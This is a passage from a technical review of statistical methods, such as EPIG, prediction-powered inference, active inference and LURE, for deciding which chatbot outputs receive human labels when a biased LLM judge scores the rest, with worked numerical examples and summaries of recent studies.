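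The first experiment tested whether the model can separate the judge's ignorance from real randomness. Lail gave the judge written descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with known biases and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls of each die. Some descriptions revealed nothing about the bias, and others almost everything. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the randomness of the die. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness.

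On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's stated confidence averaged 91 for dice whose descriptions contained no information and 15 for dice whose descriptions gave the bias almost exactly. Labelling the least confident predictions worked no better than choosing at random. However, the dice experiment could not test whether epistemic uncertainty is a better selection rule than total uncertainty. When a description contained no information, this judge predicted that all three faces were equally likely, so the two rules ranked the dice almost identically.

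The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used half of each pair's labels for fitting and selection and the other half to measure error. Every pair started with 0 to 10 visible labels, and each rule then selected 311 pairs, a tenth of the total, to receive more labels. The error for a pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares of the three answers, so it runs from 0 to 2.

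Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error in total. Random selection removed 8.3 units, ranking by total uncertainty 8.2, and ranking by low stated confidence 8.1. A simpler rule, which sent raters the pairs with the fewest labels, removed 14.3 units. The 95% interval for the difference between this rule and the epistemic ranking ran from −6.3 to 7.1.

The simple rule tied because the fitted trust in the judge was almost the same for every pair, about five labels. In the earlier example, with predicted shares of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a trust of 5, the epistemic uncertainty was 0.23 bits. Ten human labels in the same proportions would lower it to 0.09 bits and leave the total uncertainty unchanged. So when trust hardly varies, the epistemic ranking mostly follows the number of labels, which can be counted directly. Total uncertainty does not depend on that number.

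In this experiment's headline result, which was exploratory, ranking outputs by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty for the same number of labels. The planned test used a related score, the expected fall in squared error from one more label. Ranking by that score removed 12.7 units of error, 4.5 more than total uncertainty, but the difference was inconclusive (interval −2.2 to 9.4).

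The chatbot company is unlikely to see a similar gain, because almost none of its answers have human labels yet. When no answer has labels and all have the same trust, counting labels amounts to random selection, and the epistemic ranking nearly matches the ranking by total uncertainty. Lail's simulation of this case found no advantage. But in simulations where trust varied widely between items, total uncertainty did almost as badly as random selection, and the epistemic ranking came close to the best possible choice. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test this with a real judge, because the dataset would need many human labels on each item and large differences in the judge's knowledge of the items.

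### Allowing for the judge's bias

The next study tries to learn people's preferences from many judge verdicts and a smaller number of human labels. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model the log-odds that each prefers the first of two answers:

human: X·θ

judge: X·θ + W·a

X lists the differences between the two answers on features that people care about, and θ contains the weights that people give them. W lists the differences on features where the judge departs from people, and a contains the size of each departure. The researchers want to know θ. They also have to estimate a, which they call a nuisance parameter because they have no use for it otherwise.

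Estimating a uses up some of the information in the judge's verdicts. What remains for θ is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs of answers and is close to 50–50 on each. The answers in each pair differ by one unit in usefulness and one unit in length. People care only about usefulness, but the judge also has a length bias of unknown size. Each verdict contributes 0.25 to A and 0.25 to D, so both equal 25. If the more useful answer is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs, C is 0.25 × (90 − 10), or 20, and the remaining information is 25 − 20²/25 = 9. That is as much information as 36 verdicts would give if the length bias were known. If the more useful answer is longer in exactly half of the pairs, C is zero and all 25 units remain. If it is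 always longer, no information remains, however many verdicts the judge gives, and θ can be learned only from human labels.

Du and colleagues therefore choose pairs for which the remaining information is large. They also give more weight to errors in θ that would change the behaviour of a chatbot trained on the estimated preferences. They measure success by regret, which is how far that chatbot's choices would be from those of a chatbot trained on reference preferences from a separate set of human data.

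One test of selection by expected predictive information gain used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The experiment covered 17 judges and 15 combinations of budgets, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts, and was repeated on 15 random splits of the data. The method's average regret, in thousandths, was 1.99. This was 29.1% lower than the 2.81 of a matched design that used the same final estimation but ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs, and the method had lower regret on 14 of the 15 splits. A standard design that maximizes overall information about the parameters, much as BALD does, had a regret of 2.45, and random selection had 4.88. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain verdicts gave 13.42, nearly three times the regret of random selection.

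The new method predicted 58.27% of held-out individual human choices correctly, hardly better than the 58.22% for random selection. This result matters more than the regret result to a company that wants correct scores for its answers, since accuracy on human labels is much closer to its goal.

The method also solves a different allocation problem from the chatbot company's. It selects which pairs the judge should compare, but not which items go into the separate, trusted sample that humans label. The company needs to choose which outputs humans label.

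Anyone who models a judge's bias but estimates it poorly can do worse than if they had ignored it. Du and colleagues had to learn the features in W from earlier data with both human and judge verdicts. In a simulation with 960 new judge verdicts and 960 new human labels, their method did worse than the design that ignored bias when the earlier data were scarce. The two did about equally well with 960 earlier examples, and the new method was ahead with 1,920. A company that learns its slices from a pilot of 50 answers and then uses 150 labels on them has only one earlier label for every three new ones. It faces the same risk, although the exact ratio probably won't carry over from a small simulation.

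### Choosing between kinds of human label

A company can also use expected information gain to choose which kind of question to ask its raters. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that retrieve documents and then answer from them. It defines a chatbot's behavior as proper if the chatbot answers correctly when the documents contain the answer and declines to answer when they don't. A rater can check the documents, the answer or both.

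For a chatbot built on the model Qwen3.5, checking the documents had a calculated information gain of 0.345 bits about whether the chatbot behaved properly. Checking the answer gave 0.154 bits, and checking both gave 0.526. These figures were then compared with the actual estimation errors in 500 samples drawn from 10,000 questions whose correct results were known. Information gain correctly predicted that checking documents would reduce the error more than checking answers. It did not predict that, with large budgets, checking only the documents would do slightly better than checking both. By then, the first 100 fully checked questions had already provided most of the information that extra answer checks could add.

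This is some of the best evidence that calculated information gains match real improvements, although the experiment ranked only five ways to split a budget, which is much easier than ranking thousands of outputs. The ranking also depended on what the researchers wanted to estimate. When they wanted to know how often the chatbot answered correctly, checking answers helped more than checking documents, which barely helped.

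In the same study, a poor judge contributed little. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 43% of the wrong answers from one of the chatbots. Adding its verdicts on 5,000 questions to 200 human-checked ones narrowed the 95% interval for that chatbot's rate of proper behaviour from 0.094 to 0.080. If interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, about 75 more human-checked questions would have narrowed it as much. The average error of the estimate stayed almost the same. Better judges than GPT-4o-mini are now available, but a company should measure its judge's error rates before using the scores as a prior.

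### Finding the best system

Several methods use information gain to find the best of many systems. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) developed one of them, LLM Selector, in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*. It starts by treating every candidate model as equally likely to be the best. It assumes that on each question the best model has set probabilities of beating, drawing with and losing to a fixed baseline model. Suppose two candidates are equally plausible, and the best model should win 70% of the time and lose 20%. If one candidate beats the baseline on a question and the other loses, the odds between them become 70 to 20, so the winner is now 78% likely to be the best. If both win, the label doesn't change the odds between them. The method therefore looks for questions on which the leading candidates are likely to get different results.

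LLM Selector uses ten very cheap judges to predict those results before paying for a label. Each judge compares two answers by how closely their word sequences resemble those in all the models' answers. The company's situation is similar, because it would use a cheap judge to choose which outputs get expensive labels. But LLM Selector treats each judge's verdict as the label and does not model the judges' errors.

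Durmazkeser and colleagues tested LLM Selector on six benchmarks with 151 models. On three benchmarks, it needed 40% to 58% fewer labels than the strongest competing rule to find the best model every time. On the other three, it needed about as many. The labels came from GPT-4 and another LLM judge rather than from people, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when human raters disagree.

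Select-LLM, a newer method from the same group, doesn't use the earlier method's judges. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a few approximations, maximizing information gain reduces to picking the question on which the most plausible candidate models give the least similar answers. In tests with 156 models, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competitor on each of 23 datasets. The labels were reference answers, which an automatic measure compared with each model's output. The study didn't cover human preferences or LLM judges.

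On six of these datasets, an even simpler rule led at first. It picks the question on which all the candidates agree least, without considering which of them are still plausible. Its lead lasted for at most the first 16% of the budget, which could be as many as 160 labels because the budgets ranged from 200 to 1,000. Frey found a similar pattern with EPIG, which overtook a diversity rule only after about 60 labels. A company with a budget of 200 labels may use much of it while simple rules still do just as well.

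*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the company's problem because it combines a biased judge with human checks. Its goal is to find the best of several service designs, such as different ways to handle customer requests. One of its optional rules sends outputs to people at a rate proportional to the typical size of the residual. If residuals are typically 0.3 for complaints and 0.1 for routine questions, people check complaints three times as often. When two designs are close, the relevant quantity is the difference between their residuals. If the judge underrates referrals to a pharmacist by the same amount for both designs, this difference is zero and the rule sends few such answers to people.

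EPIG would often choose different outputs from the rule based on residual size, because that rule counts random disagreement among raters as well as the judge's shared errors. Counting both suits the estimation of an average, where both add to the uncertainty.

Ao and colleagues also developed a rule based on information gain that chooses which designs to run on each case and, after seeing the judge's scores, whether to request a human check. They tested it on an artificial problem with three designs whose true success rates were 60%, 57% and 54%. Running a design cost 1 unit, a human check cost 10, and the rule had to find the best design with at most a 5% chance of error. Its average cost over 1,000 runs was 4,585 units. A version that checked cases at a constant rate, whatever the judge's scores, cost 5,312 but made fewer wrong choices (30, against 47 for the full rule). A simpler version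 that ran all three designs on every case but still used the judge's scores to decide on human checks cost only 4,316. The full rule is provably optimal only as the allowed chance of error approaches zero, and it became cheaper than the simpler version when the researchers required much greater certainty.

### Gains over random choice and over simple rules

The table compares each information-based rule with random choice and with the strongest competing rule in the same experiment. For LLM Selector and Select-LLM, the competing rules included random choice, so the saving over random choice is at least as large as the saving over the strongest competing rule.

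| Experiment | Against random choice | Against the strongest other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nahal and colleagues, solubility | 29% smaller error | About level |
| Nahal and colleagues, DRD2 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Lail, sentence pairs | 81% more error removed | About level |
| Du and colleagues, chatbot preferences | 59% lower regret, almost equal accuracy | 19% lower regret |
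| LLM Selector, six benchmarks | At least the saving in the next column | 40–58% fewer labels on three, about level on three |
| Select-LLM, 23 datasets | At least the saving in the next column | 15–82% fewer labels |
| Ao and colleagues, artificial problem | 14% lower cost | 6% higher cost |

Information-based rules usually beat random choice, but a good simple rule often achieves most of the same gain. Select-LLM is the clearest exception, though its task was easier than the company's because its labels contained no rater noise and it only had to find the best candidate.

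It is hard to know in advance which simple rule will work. Choosing the most uncertain items gave the best results on solubility, did no better than random on the sentence pairs and was far worse than random on chatbot preferences. Counting labels worked on the sentence pairs only because the pairs started with different numbers of labels. An information-based rule may therefore be most useful as protection against choosing a bad simple rule. The evidence that EPIG offers this protection is weak, since it did no better than random selection on DRD2.

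For residuals, the simple alternative to EPIG is to divide the labels between slices by hand, with extra labels for small slices where the company distrusts the judge. EPIG produced roughly this kind of split in the three-slice example. None of these studies compared an information-based rule with a manual split, so nobody knows whether EPIG would do better.

Researchers could compare the selection rules without collecting new labels, because the Chatbot Arena data that Du and colleagues used already contain human votes and the verdicts of 17 judges on the same comparisons. They could hide the human votes, reveal 50 at random as a pilot, and use each rule to choose 150 more. If they then used the same residual model to predict the remaining votes under every rule, any difference in accuracy would come from the choice of labels.

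## When the aim is an average score: random selection with correction

Some companies need 10,000 correct scores less than they need to tell a regulator or a customer what average score people would give the chatbot, and how precise that figure is. The plain average of the human scores for outputs chosen by EPIG is a poor estimate of that figure, and the error can be large.

In the three-slice example, EPIG took 116 of its 200 labels from routine answers (A), 53 from drug interactions (B) and 31 from children's doses (C). Suppose raters score A answers 0.1 points above the judge on average, B answers 0.5 below and C answers 1.5 below. The average residual is −0.07 over the whole pool, where A makes up 80%, but −0.31 over the 200 labelled answers. A company that corrected the judge's average by −0.31 would understate the chatbot's score by 0.24 points. More labels would hardly help, because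 EPIG's split settles near proportions set by the square roots of the slices' shares, which keeps the error above 0.2 points.

All answers in a slice have the same EPIG, and the company breaks ties at random, so the labels within each slice are a random sample. This makes the remedy easy in this example: the company can average the residuals in each slice and weight the three averages by 80%, 15% and 5%. The resulting estimate is unbiased, with a variance of 0.0060. That is 20% higher than the 0.0050 it would get by splitting the labels in proportion to the slices' sizes instead of using EPIG's split.

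With a Gaussian process over embeddings, answers rarely tie, so EPIG picks the top answer with certainty and the others have no chance of selection in that round. Weighting cannot correct for answers that could not have been sampled, so the company has to either rely on its residual model to fill in the missing residuals or choose answers at random with known probabilities.

### Trusting the residual model

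The first option is to predict the residual of every ungraded answer, add that prediction to the judge's score, and average over the pool. Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed a general version, the active surrogate estimator (ASE), in 2022. It works with any selection rule, including EPIG, and uses what the model has learned about similar answers.

Any mistake in the model biases the estimated average, though. In the three-slice example, the company assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 for slice A's offset. If the true offset is 1.2, the model's estimate is still only 1.10 after 116 labels, which makes the pool's estimated average 0.08 points too low. That bias is about as large as the standard error the model would report, 0.07.

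*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASE did well in one setting, a hate-speech dataset, but otherwise did much worse than an estimator based on known probabilities. The test put ASE at a disadvantage because the predictive model was never updated, so the labels couldn't change ASE's estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) did update the model after every label in its regression tests. With very few labels, ASE sometimes had the lowest error of all methods, but it lost that lead as the budget grew. A model-based average is therefore most defensible when the company can afford only a few dozen labels and has good reason to trust its model.

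### Prediction-powered inference

The second option needs no model of the residuals. If the company picks M answers at random from a pool of N, their average residual is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average residual, however bad the judge is. Adding it to the judge's average gives the estimate used in prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

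estimate = (1/N) Σ_pool j(x) + (1/M) Σ_labelled [y(x) − j(x)].

Suppose the judge's average over the 10,000 answers is 3.9 and the residuals of 200 random answers average −0.3. The corrected estimate is 3.6. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.0, the estimate's standard error is 1.0/√200, or about 0.07. If the company ignored the judge and averaged the 200 human scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 0.085. Matching PPI's precision without the judge would take 288 human labels, so the 200 labels have an effective sample size of 288.

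Like a residual model with its slope fixed at 1, PPI can do worse than ignoring a judge whose scores are only loosely related to people's. A later version therefore scales the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

estimate = ȳ + λ(J − j̄),

where ȳ and j̄ are the average human and judge scores on the labelled answers, and J is the judge's average over the pool. If the labelled answers happen to be ones that the judge liked more than usual, the second term lowers the estimate. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In a large pool the best λ is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The variance of the estimate is then

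(1 − ρ²) × the variance without a judge,

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. If the judge's scores in the example also have a standard deviation of 1.2, ρ is 0.65 and the best λ is 0.65 too. The factor 1 − ρ² is 0.57, so the 200 labels are worth 348.

### How much a judge can save

The factor 1 − ρ² limits how much judge scores can help, however many there are, because more scores make J more precise but leave ρ unchanged. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, an unbiased estimator that uses labels on randomly selected outputs and ignores the outputs' content can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

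They then asked how large ρ can be when the evaluated system is as good as the judge. Let b be the share of the system's outputs that are truly correct, and let the agreement rate be the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

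The same judge can be above or below this limit, depending on what it grades. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones always has an agreement rate of 90%. When it grades a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, ρ² is 0.60 and each label is worth 2.5. When it grades one that is right 90% of the time, ρ² falls to 0.39 and each label is worth 1.6. The second chatbot makes so few mistakes that half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

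A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that accepts 90% of answers at random agrees with the truth on 82% of the better chatbot's answers, and its average verdict matches that chatbot's true accuracy of 90%. But ρ is zero, so using its verdicts saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain somewhat, and raised it slightly above two for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge. In the earlier studies they review, PPI rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50%. An equivalent method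 from 2018 gained only about 10% because the automatic metrics of the time were so poor.

A better judge may not meet the theorem's condition. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the limit rises from two to four. That is plausible where checking is easier than answering, for example when the judge sees a pharmacist's reference answer and the chatbot does not. If the company uses its strongest model as both chatbot and judge, and the judge has no such advantage, the company should expect to save at most half of its labels.

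### Unequal selection probabilities

The theorem assumes that every answer has the same chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, drop that assumption. The company gives each answer x its own probability π(x) of going to a rater and makes an independent random draw for each. The estimate becomes

estimate = (1/N) Σ_pool [ j(x) + (ξ(x)/π(x)) (y(x) − j(x)) ],

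where ξ(x) is 1 if a rater grades the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times when the draw selects it, to represent the 19 similar cases in which it would have been left out. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any probabilities above zero. With equal probabilities it reduces to PPI.

The choice of π affects only the variance. Write r for the residual y − j. The term rξ/π has mean r and variance r²(1/π − 1), so over a fixed pool

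variance = (1/N²) Σ_pool r(x)² (1/π(x) − 1).

The company wants to minimize this sum while the probabilities add up to its budget. Raising π(x) slightly reduces the sum at a rate of r(x)²/π(x)². If that rate were higher for one answer than for another, shifting some probability to the first would lower the variance. The rates are therefore equal for all answers at the best allocation, so π(x) is proportional to |r(x)|.

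Nobody knows the residuals in advance, so the practical ideal is the root of the expected squared residual, √E[r² | x]. Zrnic and Candès estimate the size of the error with a second model trained on past labels. The company could train such a model on the labels from its pilot. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use the predictor's own uncertainty. For an LLM judge, that would be close to its stated confidence, which Lail found to be a poor guide.

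EPIG doesn't rank answers by this ideal. The ideal, like Ao and colleagues' rule based on residual size, depends on rater disagreement as well as shared error. In the first round of the three-slice example, a C answer has six times the EPIG of an A answer, but its ideal probability for estimating the average is only 1.7 times as high, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 dominates the residuals in every slice. Sampling 200 labels with the ideal probabilities would give about 150 to A, 34 to B and 16 to C.

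When raters disagree more, the two rules can favor opposite choices. If the noise variance in slice A is raised to 4, an A answer has almost no EPIG, but the ideal allocation for estimating the average assigns 170 of the 200 labels to A because those answers contribute most of the uncertainty.

The ideal probabilities also change as the company learns. Once the raters' grades have established each slice's offset, the company can add the offsets to the judge's scores, leaving only noise in the residuals. If the noise is equally large in all slices, the ideal probabilities are equal, and no rule can beat random selection.

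### An example with two groups

Unequal probabilities help only if some residuals are typically much larger than others and the company knows which. Suppose residuals average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in 90% of the outputs and 1.0 in the other 10%, and the company can buy 100 labels. Random selection takes about 90 labels from the large group and 10 from the small one. The variance of the estimated average is

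(0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.0²)/100 = 0.00136.

The ideal allocation makes each group's labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation, 0.18 against 0.10, or 64 labels and 36. The variance is then

(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0)²/100 = 0.00078,

which is 42% lower. The 100 labels do the work of 173 random ones.

Now suppose the company mixes up the two standard deviations. It sends 98 labels to the large group, where the judge is accurate, and only about 2 to the small group, where the judge is inaccurate. Each of those two labels gets a very large weight. The variance is 3.6 times that of random selection, so even 28 random labels would have given a lower variance.

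Zrnic and Candès protect against such mistakes by mixing the chosen probabilities with equal ones. With a half-and-half mix, no answer's probability falls below half of what it would be under random selection. The variance can therefore never be more than about twice that of random selection, however wrong the company's beliefs are. In this example it is about 1.5 times as high when the beliefs are wrong, and most of the gain survives when they are right:

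| Selection | Labels from the large group | Labels from the small group | Variance relative to random | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.037 |
| Ideal | 64 | 36 | 0.58 | 0.028 |
| Beliefs swapped | 98 | 2 | 3.63 | 0.070 |
| Half random, beliefs right | 77 | 23 | 0.63 | 0.029 |
| Half random, beliefs swapped | 94 | 6 | 1.46 | 0.045 |

This protection is worth losing five percentage points of the gain (37% instead of 42%). Zrnic and Candès use the half-and-half mix by default when the predictor changes during labelling, and otherwise tune the proportion on past data.

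The example is favourable because there is a fivefold difference between the groups. If half of the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.8 and the other half 1.2, the ideal allocation would reduce the variance by only 4%. A company whose pilot shows differences that small should choose its labels at random.

### Picking a fixed number of labels

With independent draws, the number of labels varies, so a company that aims for 200 will usually get between about 170 and 230. Methods from active testing, a line of research on estimating a model's average error from few labels, avoid this by picking answers one at a time, without replacement, until they reach the target number. The selection probabilities can change after every pick.

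The weights then need more care, since the pool shrinks and each pick depends on the earlier ones. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that keep the estimate unbiased, in what they call the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). If q_m is the probability with which the company chose its m-th pick from the N − m + 1 answers still available, the weight of that pick is

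v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

The estimate is the average of the M labelled values, each multiplied by its weight. Under random selection q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. With 10,000 answers and 200 labels, a first pick that was three times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.35, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.9. An earlier version of the estimator weighted equally likely picks differently depending on when they were made. LURE removes that dependence.

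These weights are for estimating the average and may not help fit the residual model. As *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains, choosing hard cases makes a model's error look too large, while overfitting makes it look too small. In flexible models the two biases partly cancel, so removing only one may not improve the predictions.

A company that wants both corrected scores and an average can use LURE as a compromise. It draws answers at random, setting each answer's probability to the average of a uniform probability and one that rises with the answer's EPIG, and records the probability of every pick. The residual model gets many of the labels that EPIG favours, and the weighted residuals still give an unbiased average.

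Berrada and colleagues used LURE to estimate the average error of language models with up to 70 billion parameters on text-classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. A second model, the surrogate, predicted the likely labels, and they favoured inputs on which the evaluated model's error should be large. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. Across four datasets, four evaluated models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to evaluate a model ten times its size.

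The method did badly in one case, a set of film reviews on which the 70-billion-parameter surrogate was a poor guide to the errors of a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 inputs with the largest errors, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the inputs with large errors solved the problem. A confident surrogate probably gives mislabelled inputs a low chance of selection, so any that are sampled have both a large error and a large weight. A careless human grade on an answer that the company considered safe would cause the same problem, so it makes sense to have a second rater check any label with a large weighted residual.

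LURE has also failed on models that write out their answers instead of choosing a class. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions adapted to such models, and neither beat random selection on any of four benchmarks. Using a better measure of uncertainty didn't fix this. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights, which become large wherever the surrogate has low uncertainty about an answer that is difficult for the evaluated model.

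Their alternative is to sort the questions into groups and choose at random within each group. A cheap surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all agree form one group, and the rest are split into four by how much the answers differ in meaning. Large groups and groups where the surrogate is inconsistent get more labels, and a constant added to the allocation formula keeps any group from getting too few. Within a group all weights are equal, so one misjudged question can't dominate the estimate. The method matched the precision of random selection with 15% to 28% fewer labels.

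EPIG tends to split labels in proportion to the square roots of the slices' shares, and this study tested a split of that kind. On a set of academic questions, the error variance was 91% of that under random selection with a proportional split, 86% with a square-root split and 84% with the researchers' own rule. The ideal split, which requires knowing all the labels, reached 83%. So an EPIG-like split need not make the estimated average less accurate, provided that the company samples at random within slices and weights the slices correctly. The square-root split did well here because the smaller groups were also more variable, which won't be true of every pool. The questions had known correct answers, so the study doesn't show how much rater disagreement would reduce these gains.

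### Combining the judge's scores with unequal probabilities

LURE by itself uses no judge scores in the estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add them in prediction-powered active testing (PPAT). In the terms of the chatbot example, their estimate is

(1/M) Σ v_m [ y − λ(j − J) ],

with the LURE weights v_m and the scaling factor λ from PPI. The ideal probability of each pick is proportional to the absolute value of the term in square brackets, which they call the residualised loss. Since the human label y is unknown before selection, they replace this value by the root of its expected square under a surrogate model, and mix in some random selection.

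A company that scores outputs from 1 to 5 should not copy this formula directly, because with λ = 1 the bracket is the residual plus J, and a J of 3.9 is much larger than the residual. In the two-group example, outputs with a standard deviation of 1.0 would be only 3% more likely to be picked than those with 0.2, and the gain over random selection would shrink from 42% to 1%. Applying the weights to the residuals alone and adding J afterwards fixes this. That estimate is also unbiased, and its ideal selection probabilities are proportional to the absolute residual, as in active inference.

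Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested PPAT on four regression datasets and two image collections, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials per setting. They measured the average error of a simple model, using a stronger pretrained model as the judge. On the regression data, PPAT had a lower median squared error than random selection, LURE and ASE at nearly all budgets. It also had the lowest error on both image collections, except that with λ = 1 it only matched random selection on one of them. LURE did worse than random selection on the images, probably because the surrogate predicted the errors badly. A bad surrogate harms PPAT less because subtracting the stronger model's predictions leaves less variation for the weights to magnify.

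The gains depend on both PPAT's selection rule and its judge-based estimate. Errors were larger when PPAT's picks were combined with the LURE estimate, and also when the judge-based estimate was combined with random picks or LURE's selection rule. PPAT's 90% confidence intervals were narrower than those of the other methods and needed no more labels to reach their intended coverage. However, the experiments used no human raters or LLM judges, and the stronger model's errors may not be the kind a judge makes.

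λ needs some care as well. When human and judge scores vary about equally, λ = 1 needs a correlation above 0.5, as a fixed slope of 1 does, while λ = 0.5 reduces the variance from 0.25 upwards. A company that knows little about its judge should start with 0.5. Estimating λ from the labels usually approached the better of the two fixed values, but it introduces a small bias that fades as labels accumulate.

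### Updating the predictions while labelling

In PPI and PPAT, as tested, the judge's scores stay fixed. The company could instead correct them after every label with its residual model and use the improved scores both to choose the next answer and to compute the average. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, do this. In each round they form an estimate from three parts:

φ_t = (1/N) [ human labels so far + current predictions for all other answers + (y − f)/q_t ].

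Here y is the new label, f is the prediction for that answer before the label arrived, and q_t is the probability that the company would pick that answer. On average, the last part equals the total error of the current predictions, so each φ_t is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. The final estimate is the mean of all the φ_t.

Pro-Active Inference can pick any ungraded answer in every round, which improves on the sequential version of active inference, where answers are considered in a fixed order and a skipped answer can never be revisited. Wu and colleagues prove that its advantage over active inference with fixed predictions is largest when residuals mostly share a sign. Let B be the sum of all residuals divided by the sum of their absolute values. With ideal probabilities and a small sampling fraction, the variance of active inference is about 1/(1 − B²) times that of Pro-Active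 Inference. If 80% of the total absolute residual is negative and 20% positive, B is −0.6 and the ratio is 1.56. Active inference draws answers independently, so the number of labels varies, and when the residuals share a sign, each extra label pushes the correction in the same direction. A judge that is too generous almost everywhere produces such residuals, though the company can remove much of the problem by subtracting an overall offset first.

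Wu and colleagues compared the methods on yes-or-no outcomes from eight datasets, with budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the pool. They set aside the credit-card fraud dataset because its confidence intervals missed the true rate too often at small budgets. On the other seven, Pro-Active Inference was more efficient than sequential active inference in most settings. But it beat uniform sampling, which ignores the predictions, on only five of the seven, and PPI on only four. Those four included both collections of language-model evaluations, which covered about 2,200 models each. PPI did better on malware, HIV drug screening and a survey about online scams.

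The losses came mainly from the updates. Wu and colleagues calculated how one update of the predictor would change its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, over the whole pool. AlphaFold protein data, one of the four successes, allowed no updates. The update improved predictions on the other three successes and worsened them on the three failures. When the researchers froze the predictor at its starting point, Pro-Active Inference lost its lead over PPI where updates had helped and overtook PPI where they had hurt. A bad update makes the predictions in the estimate less accurate and also steers the selection towards the wrong answers.

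A second diagnostic helps decide whether to use the predictions at all. It divides the variance of uniform sampling by the variance that Pro-Active Inference would have with its initial predictions and probabilities. In the experiments, Pro-Active Inference gained more over uniform sampling when this ratio was higher. It did worse than uniform sampling on the HIV and survey data, where estimating the predictor's errors was harder than estimating the average directly.

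Wu and colleagues computed both diagnostics from the complete labels, which a company doesn't have, and suggest that a pilot might approximate them. With 50 pilot answers, the company could fit its residual model on 30 and check whether the corrected scores predict the human grades of the other 20 better than the judge's own scores do, though 20 labels will reveal only a large difference. If the result is unclear, using PPI with the judge's unchanged scores is safer, because PPI's validity doesn't depend on the residual model and its gain depends only on ρ.

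Updating after every label is also impractical when raters work through batches. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, give weights for labels chosen in several waves, with new selection probabilities for each wave based on all earlier labels. An answer not selected in one wave can still be selected in the next. Suppose a pilot of about 50 labels gives each of the 10,000 answers a 0.5% chance of selection, and a second wave of about 150 gives a particular answer a 3% chance. If each wave is weighted by its share of the labels, 0.25 for the pilot and 0.75 for the second wave, a pilot label gets a weight of 0.25/0.005, or 50. If this answer is selected in the second wave instead of the pilot, its weight is 0.75/(0.995 × 0.03), or about 25. The company adds up the weighted residuals, divides by 10,000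 and adds the result to the judge's average. The pilot labels both guide the second wave and count towards the final estimate. The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples as long as every answer keeps a real chance of selection in each wave.

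## How the selection goes wrong and how to notice

### A slice that the company wrongly trusts

A rule that always picks the answer with the highest EPIG can leave a slice without labels. Suppose that, in the three-slice example, the company had moved 200 answers about vaccines (2% of the pool) out of slice A into their own slice. The judge seemed reliable on vaccines, so the company gave this slice's offset a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the judge actually scores these answers two points too high. With a budget of 200 labels, even the last label gains about 0.00002 nats in the other slices, while a vaccine answer has an EPIG of only about 0.000001 nats. The other slices would get more than 1,000 labels before a rater saw the first vaccine answer. The budget therefore runs out before any label can correct the mistake, and the model's estimates still show the vaccine scores as accurate.

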